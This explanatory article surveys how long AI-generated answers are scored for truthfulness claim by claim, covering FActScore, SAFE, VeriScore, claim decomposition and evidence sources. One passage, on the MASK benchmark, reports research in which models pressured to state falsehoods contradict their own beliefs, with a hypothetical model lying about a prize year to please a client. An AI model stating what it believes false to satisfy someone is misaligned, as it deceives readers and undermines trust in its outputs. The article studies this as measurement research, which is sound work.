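# Measuring truthfulness in long AI-generated text claim by claim

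## Why check a long answer claim by claim?

Claim-by-claim checking measures how truthful a long text is. A person or a program splits the text into short statements, looks for evidence on each, decides whether the evidence supports it, and combines the verdicts, usually into a percentage. Researchers apply it mostly to text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models answer open questions in whole paragraphs, which tend to mix correct statements with errors and claims that are hard to check.

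A short answer, such as "1415" for the year of a battle, can be marked right or wrong as a whole. A biography makes many claims, and they may not all be right. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for short biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. The answers averaged 110 to 155 words and 26 to 41 separate pieces of information, depending on the system. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the information but not the rest, so even a single sentence is often too much to judge as a whole.

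Giving a long text a single verdict requires a rule for texts that mix supported and unsupported claims. The strict rule fails the whole text if any part of it lacks support. Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sample texts. Two thirds of the information in one is supported, compared with a tenth in the other, yet both score zero under the strict rule. A label such as "partly supported" would keep the better text from failing, but annotators would have to judge for themselves how much support counts as "partly", and they may well disagree.

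The strict rule also penalizes longer answers. Suppose that a model gets each statement right with probability 95% and, for simplicity, that its errors are independent. The probability that a ten-statement answer has no errors is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With forty statements, it falls to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, even though the model is just as reliable on each statement.

Whole-answer verdicts are still useful. A patient reading about drug doses may care less about the share of correct statements than about whether there is any mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of answers with any factual error, measured on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. An older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, reports errors both by statement and by answer. The model o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect statements than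 GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but a slightly higher share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). It also made more correct statements per answer, 7.7 against 6.8. The gaps are small and may be noise, but they show how the choice of unit could change which model looks better.

### A worked example

This sentence describes an invented scientist: "Born in Bergen in 1951, Mara Lindqvist worked at the University of Oslo and won the Holm Prize in 1988 for her research on cod migration, the first woman to do so."

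Suppose that the only evidence is a page on the university's website, also invented: "Mara Lindqvist (born Bergen, 1951) joined the University of Oslo in 1979 as a marine biologist. In 1989 Lindqvist received the Holm Prize for work on the migration of cod." A checker could set the two side by side like this:

| | Claim | Evidence on the page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mara Lindqvist was born in Bergen. | Same birthplace | Supported |
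| 2 | Mara Lindqvist was born in 1951. | Same year | Supported |
| 3 | Mara Lindqvist worked at the University of Oslo. | Joined in 1979 | Supported |
| 4 | Mara Lindqvist won the Holm Prize in 1988. | Prize in 1989 | Unsupported |
| 5 | Mara Lindqvist won the Holm Prize for her research on cod migration. | Same reason for the prize | Supported |
| 6 | Mara Lindqvist was the first woman to win the Holm Prize. | Nothing | Unsupported |

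Each row holds a *claim*, a statement from the text that a reader can judge on its own. The claims are meant to be *atomic claims*, which each carry only one piece of information. Many papers write "atomic fact" or "atomic proposition" instead, and *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) notes that the terms are often interchangeable. "Claim" is safer than "fact" because a claim may be false.

Splitting the sentence into the six rows is called *decomposition*, and researchers usually have a language model do it. The original sentence ends with "the first woman to do so", which is unclear on its own, so row 6 supplies the name and the prize. This rewriting is called *decontextualisation*, and it can take more than replacing a pronoun with a name. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that has been discussing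 George Harrison's first solo album and then answers a further question with "he was 25 years old". "George Harrison was 25 years old" still can't be checked because it doesn't say when, so the claim also has to mention the album's release.

The university page is the *evidence source*. In other cases it might be Wikipedia, web search results, or the document being summarized. The person or model that compares the claim with the evidence is the *verifier*. The verifier checks for *entailment*, which means that if the page is true, the claim must be true as well. The wording need not match, so "joined the University of Oslo as a marine biologist" entails "worked at the University of Oslo". Rashkin and colleagues turn this into a test that an untrained person can apply by putting "According to" and the source in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree. They allow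 some reasoning, so a page with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports the claim about his age even though it doesn't state his age.

Row 4 is less clear than it looks. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers, uses three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information. Its annotators were told to be cautious with "refuted". For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. By the same standard, evidence that someone won a prize in 1989 refutes the claim that they won it in 1988 only if nobody can win it twice.

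Many systems avoid the problem by using only two labels, but this loses some information. *EAVer* (2026) instructs its verifier to label a claim "unsupported" even if the evidence only fails to confirm it. Rows 4 and 6 then get the same verdict, though the page contains a reason to doubt one and nothing about the other.

The last step is to calculate the share of claims that have support, called *factual precision*. Four of the six claims have support, so the sentence's precision is 4/6, or 67%. Precision ignores what a text leaves out, so an answer consisting only of "Mara Lindqvist was born in Bergen" would score 100%. *Factual recall* accounts for omissions. It is the share of the information a text ought to contain that it states correctly, so someone must first decide what the text ought to contain. Precision also depends on how the text is split. As Huang points out, two models that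 split the same text into different numbers of claims will produce different scores. If rows 4 and 5 were merged into "won the Holm Prize in 1988 for her research on cod migration", the wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported even though the reason is right, leaving three supported claims out of five, or 60%.

### Truth, support, belief and the overall picture

The 67% is the share of claims that one particular page supports, which may differ from the share that are true. Lindqvist may well have been the first woman to win the prize, and the page may have the wrong year. Lage and Ostermann (2025) likewise note in *OpenFActScore* that generated text can go beyond the source and still be factual.

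A claim can look unsupported because the checker stopped at the wrong page. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims from the search-based system PerplexityAI that their annotators had marked as unsupported, and judged 10% of the markings to be mistakes. In one case, PerplexityAI had written that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. Arbore's Wikipedia page did not mention this, but the page on *Românul* did. Thirty claims from one system are too few to give a general error rate.

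Researchers have good reason to measure whether a source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, because a verifier can compare the claim with a page but cannot consult the facts directly. Min and colleagues therefore define their score relative to a source that users consider reliable. Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgements of factuality and leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment. In both cases, how well the score indicates truth depends on how reliable the source is.

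In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a model's beliefs are true (accuracy) from whether its statements match its beliefs (honesty). Whether language models believe anything in the human sense is disputed, so they use a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask about the same matter several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes, and compare that belief with its earlier statement.

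Suppose a model gives 1989 whenever someone neutrally asks for the year of Lindqvist's prize, but writes 1988 in a press release because the client wants the earlier date. By this definition, the model has lied. Another model learned the wrong year in training and writes 1988 by mistake. A claim checker marks both sentences the same way.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). These figures do not apply directly to long answers today, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the test covers single statements made under pressure. They are still a reason not to treat a higher factual score as a sign of greater honesty.

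Finally, a text can mislead its reader even when every claim in it is true. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England whose individual claims are true. It describes how Mary lost her place in the line of succession but leaves out how she regained it.

### Outside evidence and the model's own doubt

An alternative to checking claims against outside evidence is to estimate how unsure the model is of what it wrote. One can ask it for the year of Lindqvist's prize ten times and see how often it answers 1988, or ask it how likely the claim is to be correct. The result is a *claim confidence*, a number from 0 to 1. It is useful only to the extent that it has good *calibration*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of claims with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

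Checking a model's answers for consistency and confidence works even when there is nothing to look up, which helps with subjects such as an obscure marine biologist, about whom little may have been written. But a model that has learned the wrong year from a dozen web pages will repeat it consistently and with high confidence. Consistency is evidence of what the model has learned, and it supports the truth of a claim only to the extent that what the model learned is accurate.

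A model's memory can be a poor substitute for evidence when checking claims. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Human annotators had put the factual precision of these biographies at 42.5%. ChatGPT's estimate was 82.1% from memory alone and 47.6% when it was given passages from Wikipedia. For PerplexityAI's biographies, its estimate from memory was much closer, at 74.8% compared with the human figure of 71.5%. Relying on memory is therefore not always misleading, but nobody could have known in advance which set of biographies ChatGPT would misjudge.

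Some recent systems mix the two approaches to reduce the number of searches. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which first judges the claims it is confident about and searches only for the others. A system of this type in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a confidence threshold of 0.995. The verifier in *EAVer* groups claims by the person or thing they concern, rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low, and runs a search for the group if it rates any claim below high. All six Lindqvist claims would probably be in one group and share one search.

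In these systems, though, the confidence measured is the verifier's, and the verifier may be a different model from the one that wrote the text. It may have high confidence in a claim that the original model generated with low confidence. Both models may also make the same error, and the false claim could then pass without anyone checking a source.

### Where the method came from

People were splitting texts into small units of content well before language models could write a decent biography. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method for grading summaries. Several people summarise the same material, and annotators pick out the content units in these summaries, each no longer than a clause. Each unit's weight is the number of people who included it. If four people summarised Lindqvist's career, and all four mentioned the prize but only one mentioned the birthplace,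 the prize would have a weight of 4 and the birthplace a weight of 1. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

The Pyramid method measured whether a summary included the important content, not whether that content was true. Min and colleagues cite its content units as a forerunner of their own, but they do not weight their units by importance, so a person's birthplace counts as much as a prize that person won.

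Research on fact verification introduced the question of whether claims are true, using claims that were already written separately and didn't need to be split out of a longer text. For *FEVER*, annotators wrote short claims based on Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for instance by negating them or swapping one name for another. This produced 185,445 claims, which annotators then labelled without seeing the original sentence. Some claims need evidence from two pages. For example, confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States takes one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

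Thorne and colleagues' first system for the task looked for relevant documents, chose sentences from them, and judged whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it, or did neither. It picked the right label 50.9% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. When it also had to produce the right evidence, the figure fell to 31.9%. Choosing the sentences was the hardest part.

Once language models were writing long answers, researchers combined the small units used in grading summaries with the evidence and verdicts used in fact verification. Min and colleagues introduced a prominent early example, FActScore. The four methods that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* applies in 2026 all still split a text and check the pieces, but they differ in how finely they split it, where they look for evidence and how they reach a verdict.

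## How do the standard scoring systems work?

Most work on claim-by-claim scoring builds on FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024). FActScore checks short biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE uses web search to handle other subjects, and VeriScore is designed to leave out statements that no search could confirm or refute.

### FActScore: biographies against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues calculate the factual precision of each answer and then take the average:

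FActScore of a language model = (sum of the factual precision of its answers) ÷ (number of prompts it answers)

The average excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to answer questions it would get wrong. Each answer also has the same weight, whatever its length. If 9 of 10 claims are supported in one answer and 20 of 40 in another, the average is 70%, although only 29 of the 50 claims (58%) are supported.

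The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that information in the source does not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia because it covers people well and is fairly consistent.

Even there, the assumptions hold only roughly. Annotators disagreed over whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", because he had produced one music video. Wikipedia's page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave two years for the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See, so it could support or contradict either date. Min and colleagues advise against using the score for debatable subjects or with sources that often conflict.

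To get reliable scores, the researchers first had people check the claims. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from five levels of fame and four regions of the world, and gave each system the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name. InstructGPT split each answer into a draft list of claims. Annotators then corrected the list, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience, looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. When two of them labelled the same answer, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. Annotation cost about $4 per answer.

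The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. These systems are long out of date, but the patterns are still of interest. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in their answers. PerplexityAI could have scored close to 100% by copying from the right Wikipedia page. Its citations were no guide to accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences had one, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported sentences.

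The "irrelevant" label has a large effect on these scores. Annotators used it for off-topic statements and for details that depended on an unsupported claim. For example, if Wikipedia did not confirm that a singer had appeared in a certain programme, they labelled the claim that the programme was a TV show irrelevant. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims are counted in the total, where they lower the score just as unsupported claims do. Excluding them would raise InstructGPT's score to about 49% and PerplexityAI's to about 85%. PerplexityAI would gain more because fewer of its remaining claims lacked support.

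### The automatic version of FActScore

Paying people $4 per answer is too expensive for routine testing, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits each sentence into claims, this time without human correction. For each claim, the program finds the five most relevant passages on the person's Wikipedia page. It then prompts a language model with these passages, the claim and the question "True or False?"

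The verifiers were ChatGPT and a small version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. Min and colleagues also tried adding a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how likely another model is to fill it back in using the Wikipedia text. In that version, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

| Who checks the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
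|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA with passages and hidden-word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but this holds only if one picks the best version for each system. Adding the hidden-word test brings LLaMA's estimates very close to the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but makes its estimate for PerplexityAI almost ten points too low. Someone scoring a new model can't know which version suits it without paying for human checks. Min and colleagues recommend running both the ChatGPT version and the LLaMA version with the hidden-word test, which both rank the three systems correctly.

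A total score can also be accurate when many of the individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT was better than LLaMA at identifying individual unsupported claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected, which raised its totals. Random verdicts would give InstructGPT a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the score human annotators gave it.

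The estimator made large comparisons affordable. Min and colleagues used it to score 6,500 biographies by twelve language models and by human writers, which would have cost about $26,000 to check by hand. The human biographies scored higher than those of every model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 made far more claims per answer (61 compared with 37), a difference the score doesn't measure.

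### SAFE: revised claims and web search

FActScore must be given the page to check in advance, and the support for a true claim may be on another page, as with Zamfir Arbore's work for *Românul*. Replacing Wikipedia with a search engine creates a new problem, because FActScore splits each sentence on its own and leaves pronouns in place. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, it can produce the claim "His notable film credits include *The Game*." This does little harm when every claim is checked against Flaherty's page, but a search engine given only that sentence can't identify who "his" refers to.

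Wei and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to later descriptions, it works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that the instructions for this step were FActScore's, with a short task description added.
2. The model decontextualises each claim, for example by replacing "his" with "Lanny Flaherty's".
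3. The model decides whether each claim is relevant to the original question and sets aside those that are not.
4. For each remaining claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and searches again, for up to five rounds. It then decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

According to *PASS-FC* (2025), SAFE reports how many claims are supported, not supported and irrelevant. It excludes irrelevant claims when calculating precision, whereas FActScore's human scores count them against the model.

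*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) compared the automatic systems on 786 claims from biographies. Human annotators, who could use the whole internet, agreed with SAFE on 84.5% of the claims and with FActScore on 70.0%. The test favours SAFE because FActScore is designed only to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, but it shows how often FActScore's verdict differs from what a person would find online. SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when it processed claims one after another, while FActScore took 40 seconds and cost $0.02.

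Much of SAFE's extra work seems unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues noticed that its repeated searches often returned the same results. Their alternative, BAFE, checks every claim against Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for those that fail. It agreed with the annotators on 89.3% of claims, took about 7 minutes and cost $0.07 per answer. They tested agreement only on biographies, where Wikipedia is especially useful, so the advantage may be smaller on other subjects.

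Researchers disagree about whether SAFE should check claims for relevance. Song and colleagues tried the check on 211 claims from five texts. It removed 11% of them, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For instance, in an answer about beautifully decorated castles, it removed the construction dates of the castle the answer gave as an example. Zhao and colleagues left the check out of BAFE, saying they had not seen completely irrelevant statements in model answers.

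Other models do make claims that are supported but off topic. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) found them in about two fifths of the long answers from several versions of a small Llama model. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version wrote that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. Such filler raises the score unless a relevance check removes it, and that check is still unreliable. Among claims whose relevance two annotators agreed on, they confirmed only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels from the paper's language-model filter.

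### VeriScore: only claims that evidence could settle

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in an answer, including statements that nobody could verify. In an example from Song and colleagues, an answer can lose points for comparing betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape, because no source supports the comparison. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, roughly those about events or states that a reliable source could confirm, and skips advice, opinions and fiction.

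VeriScore also combines splitting and revision in a single step. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time, using a "sliding window" that contains the current sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if the answer responds to one. Suppose an answer about the invented scientist Mara Lindqvist contains the sentence "She was the first woman to receive it." The earlier sentences name Lindqvist and the Holm Prize, so the model can immediately write "Mara Lindqvist was the first woman to receive the Holm Prize."

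Human judges preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, but the setup may have favored VeriScore. To save money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims that the judges complained about. They also told the judges to look for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

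VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, word for word. It collects up to ten results and gives the verifier their titles, links and *snippets*, the short extracts that appear on a results page. It does not open the web pages themselves, so it can miss good evidence. In one case, the snippets did not mention that Google maintains Angular, a tool for building websites, but a notice at the bottom of one of the pages did.

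In principle, a claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none. It is contradicted if the evidence contradicts some part and nothing backs that part. Otherwise, it is inconclusive, because the evidence either doesn't address some part or both backs and contradicts it. For example, the claim "Mara Lindqvist won the Holm Prize in 1988 for her research on cod migration" is inconclusive if the snippets confirm the prize and the research but give no year.

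Song and colleagues merge "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". Only 9 of the 320 claims that people checked were contradicted, and language models did worse when they had to choose among all three labels. Most "unsupported" claims are therefore ones for which the search found too little evidence, so a low VeriScore is weak evidence that a text contains falsehoods.

The final score, F1@K, comes from SAFE and rewards an answer for the number of supported claims as well as for their share.

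### What each system checks, and at what cost

| | FActScore (automatic) | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it checks | All | All that pass the relevance check | Only those it considers verifiable |
| How it handles pronouns | Leaves them in place | Rewrites each claim separately | Resolves them while splitting |
| Evidence | Five passages from one Wikipedia page | Up to five rounds of Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim, up to ten snippets |
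| Reported cost per answer | $0.02 | $0.49 | About $2.60 |
| Reported time per answer | 40 seconds | 29 minutes | About 100 seconds |

The figures for FActScore and SAFE come from Zhao and colleagues. VeriScore's cost is based on Song and colleagues' bill of $1,038 for 400 answers by GPT-4o. The answers differ in length and the models differ in price, so the table does not show that VeriScore is inherently more expensive than SAFE. Song and colleagues also trained two small open models to do the splitting and checking, which removes most of the cost.

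In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) explain where VeriScore's time goes. An average answer in their data has 14 sentences and 23 verifiable claims, so VeriScore needs 60 operations: 14 calls to the splitting model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. SAFE needs more, because it revises each claim, checks its relevance and may search for it five times. *EAVer* points out that all three systems also treat every claim separately, so they may search for the same person repeatedly.

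The choice of evidence source can matter more than any of these procedural differences. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice with the same verifier, once against web search results and once against the person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia, which supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Some of the missing support was probably in the article but not in the short passages the program picked out. Switching sources also changed which versions of the model scored higher.

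An earlier test seems to contradict this. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE and reported very little effect. The number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with the original, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a large shift, because it would stay the same if every answer lost the same number of supported claims. The test also covered a wider range of subjects and didn't limit its search to a single article.

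A source that is too narrow can reverse a comparison between people and models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* scored human and AI summaries of research papers for the general public. When the summarized paper was the only evidence, the human summaries scored 68.9%, below all five models (72.4% to 75.2%), because human writers had added background that was true but not in the paper. Their score recovered once the checkers could also search the web.

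### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now run these systems in their original form. The original FActScore requires paid access to OpenAI's models, and its alternative verifier requires the first LLaMA model, which is no longer easy to obtain. Lage and Ostermann therefore released OpenFActScore, which can use any compatible model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

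Lage and Ostermann used Min and colleagues' human annotations to choose models for their scoring system. When checking claims, Google's Gemma came within 1.7 to 6.3 points of the human scores. Olmo, a model whose training data is public, was far too lenient and gave InstructGPT 67.1%, compared with the human score of 42.5%. The two models resembled the human annotators about equally when splitting sentences into claims. Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma for checking and Olmo for splitting, because of its openness.

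They then scored biographies by ten language models. The results correlated at over 0.99 with those from both original versions of the estimator, and the ranking of the models matched that of the version that uses ChatGPT. However, the scores were much lower. GPT-4 received 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the two original versions. The difference may come from how Olmo splits the text, since Gemma had not been consistently stricter than people when it judged the human-corrected claims. Lage and Ostermann did not test this explanation. OpenFActScore is suitable for ranking models, but its scores are not comparable with published FActScores.

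Researchers still regularly use VeriScore with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5, and Amatya and colleagues chose it in October 2026 to compare five methods of making models more factual. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* runs FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore with GPT-5.4 for all the splitting and checking, and adds the document being summarized to the evidence. It describes VeriScore as using five search results per claim and giving each claim a score between 0 and 1, whereas Song and colleagues describe up to ten results and a choice between two labels.

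Other versions are designed to be faster. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small Llama model on VeriScore's output to extract and judge all the claims in a single call. Their system, VeriFastScore, first searches for evidence on each sentence, then gives the model the whole answer and all the evidence. It is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for whole models, so it is better suited to comparing models than to judging a particular answer. It reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave a different verdict on about 18% and missed 15%. Another system, FaStFact, splits larger chunks of text at a time and reads whole documents instead of snippets. *ElementCheck* uses it for comparison, alongside SAFE, VeriScore and VeriFastScore.

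Evaluators sometimes reuse a benchmark's questions without its original scoring method. OpenAI has tested its GPT-5 models with web browsing on the FActScore prompts and on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that Wei and colleagues published with SAFE. A result labelled "FActScore" may therefore refer only to the biography questions, not to the original way of checking the answers. Results can also change with the version of the questions. Amatya and colleagues found that the same model's scores shifted by about 19 points when they used a LongFact set regenerated in 2026.

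## What counts as one claim?

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all count claims, so their results depend on where one claim ends and the next begins. There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a statement into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a statement that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits easily into one claim about each state. But the claim about California also implies that at least one state has such a ban, that California has banned something, and that California exists. Any of these could count as a separate claim.

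People can split a sentence into much smaller claims than current programs do. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) manually split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and films into 15 claims, including separate ones for the month, day and year of death. FActScore's method found six claims in the same sentence, and four other methods that prompt a language model found between five and eight.

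*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) calls the definition of "atomic" contentious. Annotators split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, and the researchers tested how well language models, all either small or now old, could reproduce the lists. Given three worked examples, the best model scored about 21 out of 100 for exact matches and 44 when similar wording also counted. A model trained on 350 of the answers scored 41 and 64. Two different lists can both be reasonable, so the low scores don't mean that most of the models' claims were wrong.

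Researchers also disagree about whether claims should be as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues require a claim to be indivisible, true to the original meaning, checkable and understandable on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) also limits each claim to one checkable assertion, and adds that the list of claims should cover the whole sentence, keep every person or thing the sentence mentions and avoid near-duplicates. By contrast, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has people judge claims for verifiability, coherence, clarity, completeness and uniqueness, but not for size. Metropolitansky and Larson deliberately leave size out because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting claims, and because earlier studies did not find that smaller claims consistently make fact-checking more accurate.

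### How much the unit changes the score

Wanner and colleagues measured how the method of splitting text into claims affects FActScore. They used biographies from Min and colleagues, for which 12 language models each wrote about 500 people. They changed only the splitting method and kept the texts, the Wikipedia evidence and the verifier the same.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Average FActScore |
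|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Another prompt with FActScore's examples | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with examples based on Russell's philosophy | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| PredPatt, a program that extracts claims from grammar | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |

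PredPatt accounts for most of the range. It produces some nonsensical claims, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and it scores GPT-4 lower than ChatGPT (35.6% against 36.8%), whereas FActScore's own prompt scores GPT-4 higher (55.9% against 52.2%). The five methods that prompt a language model to split the text have averages within 2.3 points of one another, but the gap can be larger for a single model. GPT-4, for example, scores between 51.1% and 56.1%. A difference of a few points between two published scores may therefore come from the splitting. Finer splitting does not consistently raise or lower the score, since the methods that produce the fewest and the most claims both average 33.0%.

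Wanner and colleagues' *DecompScore* measures how well a method splits text into claims. A language model checks each claim against the sentence it came from instead of against Wikipedia. The score is the average number of claims per biography that pass this check, so adding claims that the sentence does not make does not raise the score.

The method with the highest DecompScore, 42.3, takes its rules from philosophy. Bertrand Russell's logical atomism holds that the simplest facts are properties of individuals or relations between them. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, which builds on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, breaks sentences down in a similar way but also treats events as individuals. On this analysis, the claim about the invented scientist, "Mara Lindqvist won the Holm Prize in 1988," has five parts: there was an event, it was a win, the winner was Lindqvist, the thing won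 was the Holm Prize, and it happened in 1988. Wanner and colleagues split 21 example sentences by hand following these rules and showed some of them to the language model as a guide.

One weakness of DecompScore is that it rewards claims few readers would want to check. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes 13 claims, including that he was born on the 31st day of a month and that he was born before the year of the Apollo 11 mission. Both follow from the sentence, so both would raise the score. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what the best DecompScore for a text would be. The measure identifies methods that produce many faithful claims, but those methods may not be the most useful.

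The examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instructions. The first two methods in the table use the same examples with different instructions, and their results are almost identical. Changing the whole prompt can still make a large difference. *CREDENCE* reports that giving each model its own prompt, as was done earlier, created a gap of up to 0.14 in a measure of splitting quality, so it uses the same prompt for all its models.

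### What small claims leave out

An "unsupported" verdict on a small claim points to a particular error, but splitting text into small claims can remove information needed to check them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The paper compares its own system, also called TriQua, with VeriScore and with RefChecker, which turns text into *triples* of a subject, a relation and an object.

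| System | How it splits the sentence |
|---|---|
| RefChecker | (1) France has a population of 64.5 million. (2) That population figure was recorded in 2026. (3) That population figure excludes overseas departments. |
| VeriScore | (1) In 2026, the population of France without its overseas departments was 64.5 million. |
| TriQua | (1) France has a population of 64.5 million, with two attached details: the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. |

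RefChecker's first claim omits the date and the exclusion. A page that includes the overseas departments would give a higher figure and seem to contradict the claim, even if the original sentence was right. VeriScore's version avoids this problem, but a wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported, and the verdict would not show which part was unsupported.

Sentences like this are common. When Liu and colleagues ran TriQua, it attached at least one detail of this kind to 44% of the statements it extracted from ChatGPT's biographies and 39% of those from GPT-4's answers to LongFact questions.

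Missing context can also make a false claim look true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a page about another Ann Jansson may appear to confirm it.

Readers can't easily tell from a claim alone whether it has enough context. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and judged that 13 (3.2%) needed the surrounding text. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that such judgements can miss the problem. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete. But if the original sentence was about Smith's comments on a podcast about electric vehicles, a verifier might search, find that Smith opposes regulation of AI, and reject the claim.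 Conversely, a claim that "the court" stopped the Florida recount and helped George W. Bush become president looks incomplete, but it can only mean the US Supreme Court.

They therefore test whether the missing context changes the verdict. A language model adds as much context to the claim as it can, and the system searches for evidence on both versions. With Google as the search engine, the two versions received different verdicts for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the splitting method. This is much higher than the other study's 3.2%, though the two studies used different texts. Some verdicts may also have differed because of chance variation in the search results or mistakes by the verifier.

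### How much context should a claim carry?

FActScore calls for short statements with "one piece of information" each, but does not define what counts as one piece. Its claims often repeat earlier ones with a detail added. It split one sentence about the mathematician John Nash into nine claims, six of which mention that his degrees were in mathematics. If the field were wrong, all six would be unsupported, but a wrong year would affect only one.

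VeriScore counts a single event or state as one claim, together with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore one claim. Song and colleagues argue that some claims lose their meaning when split further, such as the claim that a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and evidence for the reputation would not establish that the victory strengthened the reputation. Such claims are more common outside biographies. In samples of 200, FActScore's biography claims averaged 7 words, while VeriScore's claims from answers to everyday questions averaged 12.

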